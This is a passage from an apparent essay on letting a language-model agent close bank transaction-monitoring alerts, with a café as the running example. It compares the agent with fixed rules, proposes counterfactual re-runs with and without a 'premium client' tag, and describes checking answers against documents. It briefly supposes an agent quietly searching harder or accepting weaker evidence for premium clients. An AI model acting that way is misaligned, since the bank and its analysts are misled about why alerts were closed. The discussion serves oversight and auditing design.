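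The agent can still influence the outcome through the answers it supplies. Luo and colleagues similarly note that when a language model writes a program for software to run, hidden influences can affect which program it writes. The café's agent might search harder for an invoice, or accept a vaguer one, because the client is premium. But the bank can now run the agent with and without the premium tag and compare each answer. If "genuine invoice" changes from yes to no, the bank knows the tag affected that answer. An analyst can also check the answer against the document, which nobody can do with a sentence about what the agent found persuasive.

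The bank loses the agent's ability to handle cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the café took extra cash because of a one-off street festival. An agent might find the festival notice and reasonably close the alert, while the rule would compare the cash with last year's and send the case to an analyst. Each such case reduces the saving that led the bank to buy the agent. Adding a question such as "is there another good explanation?" would recover some of that saving but return the decision to the language model.

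The published figures do not show how large this loss would be. The rules that Torres and colleagues tested had a precision of only 0.18, but they used alert scores or simple thresholds, not the retrieved evidence. A fairer comparison would have applied rules to the evidence their language model received. A bank could run that comparison on its own closed alerts, counting how many the rule would have sent to analysts and how many of those turned out to matter. It could then let the rule close the alerts that meet every condition, and use counterfactual re-runs only on a sample of the alerts the agent still decides.
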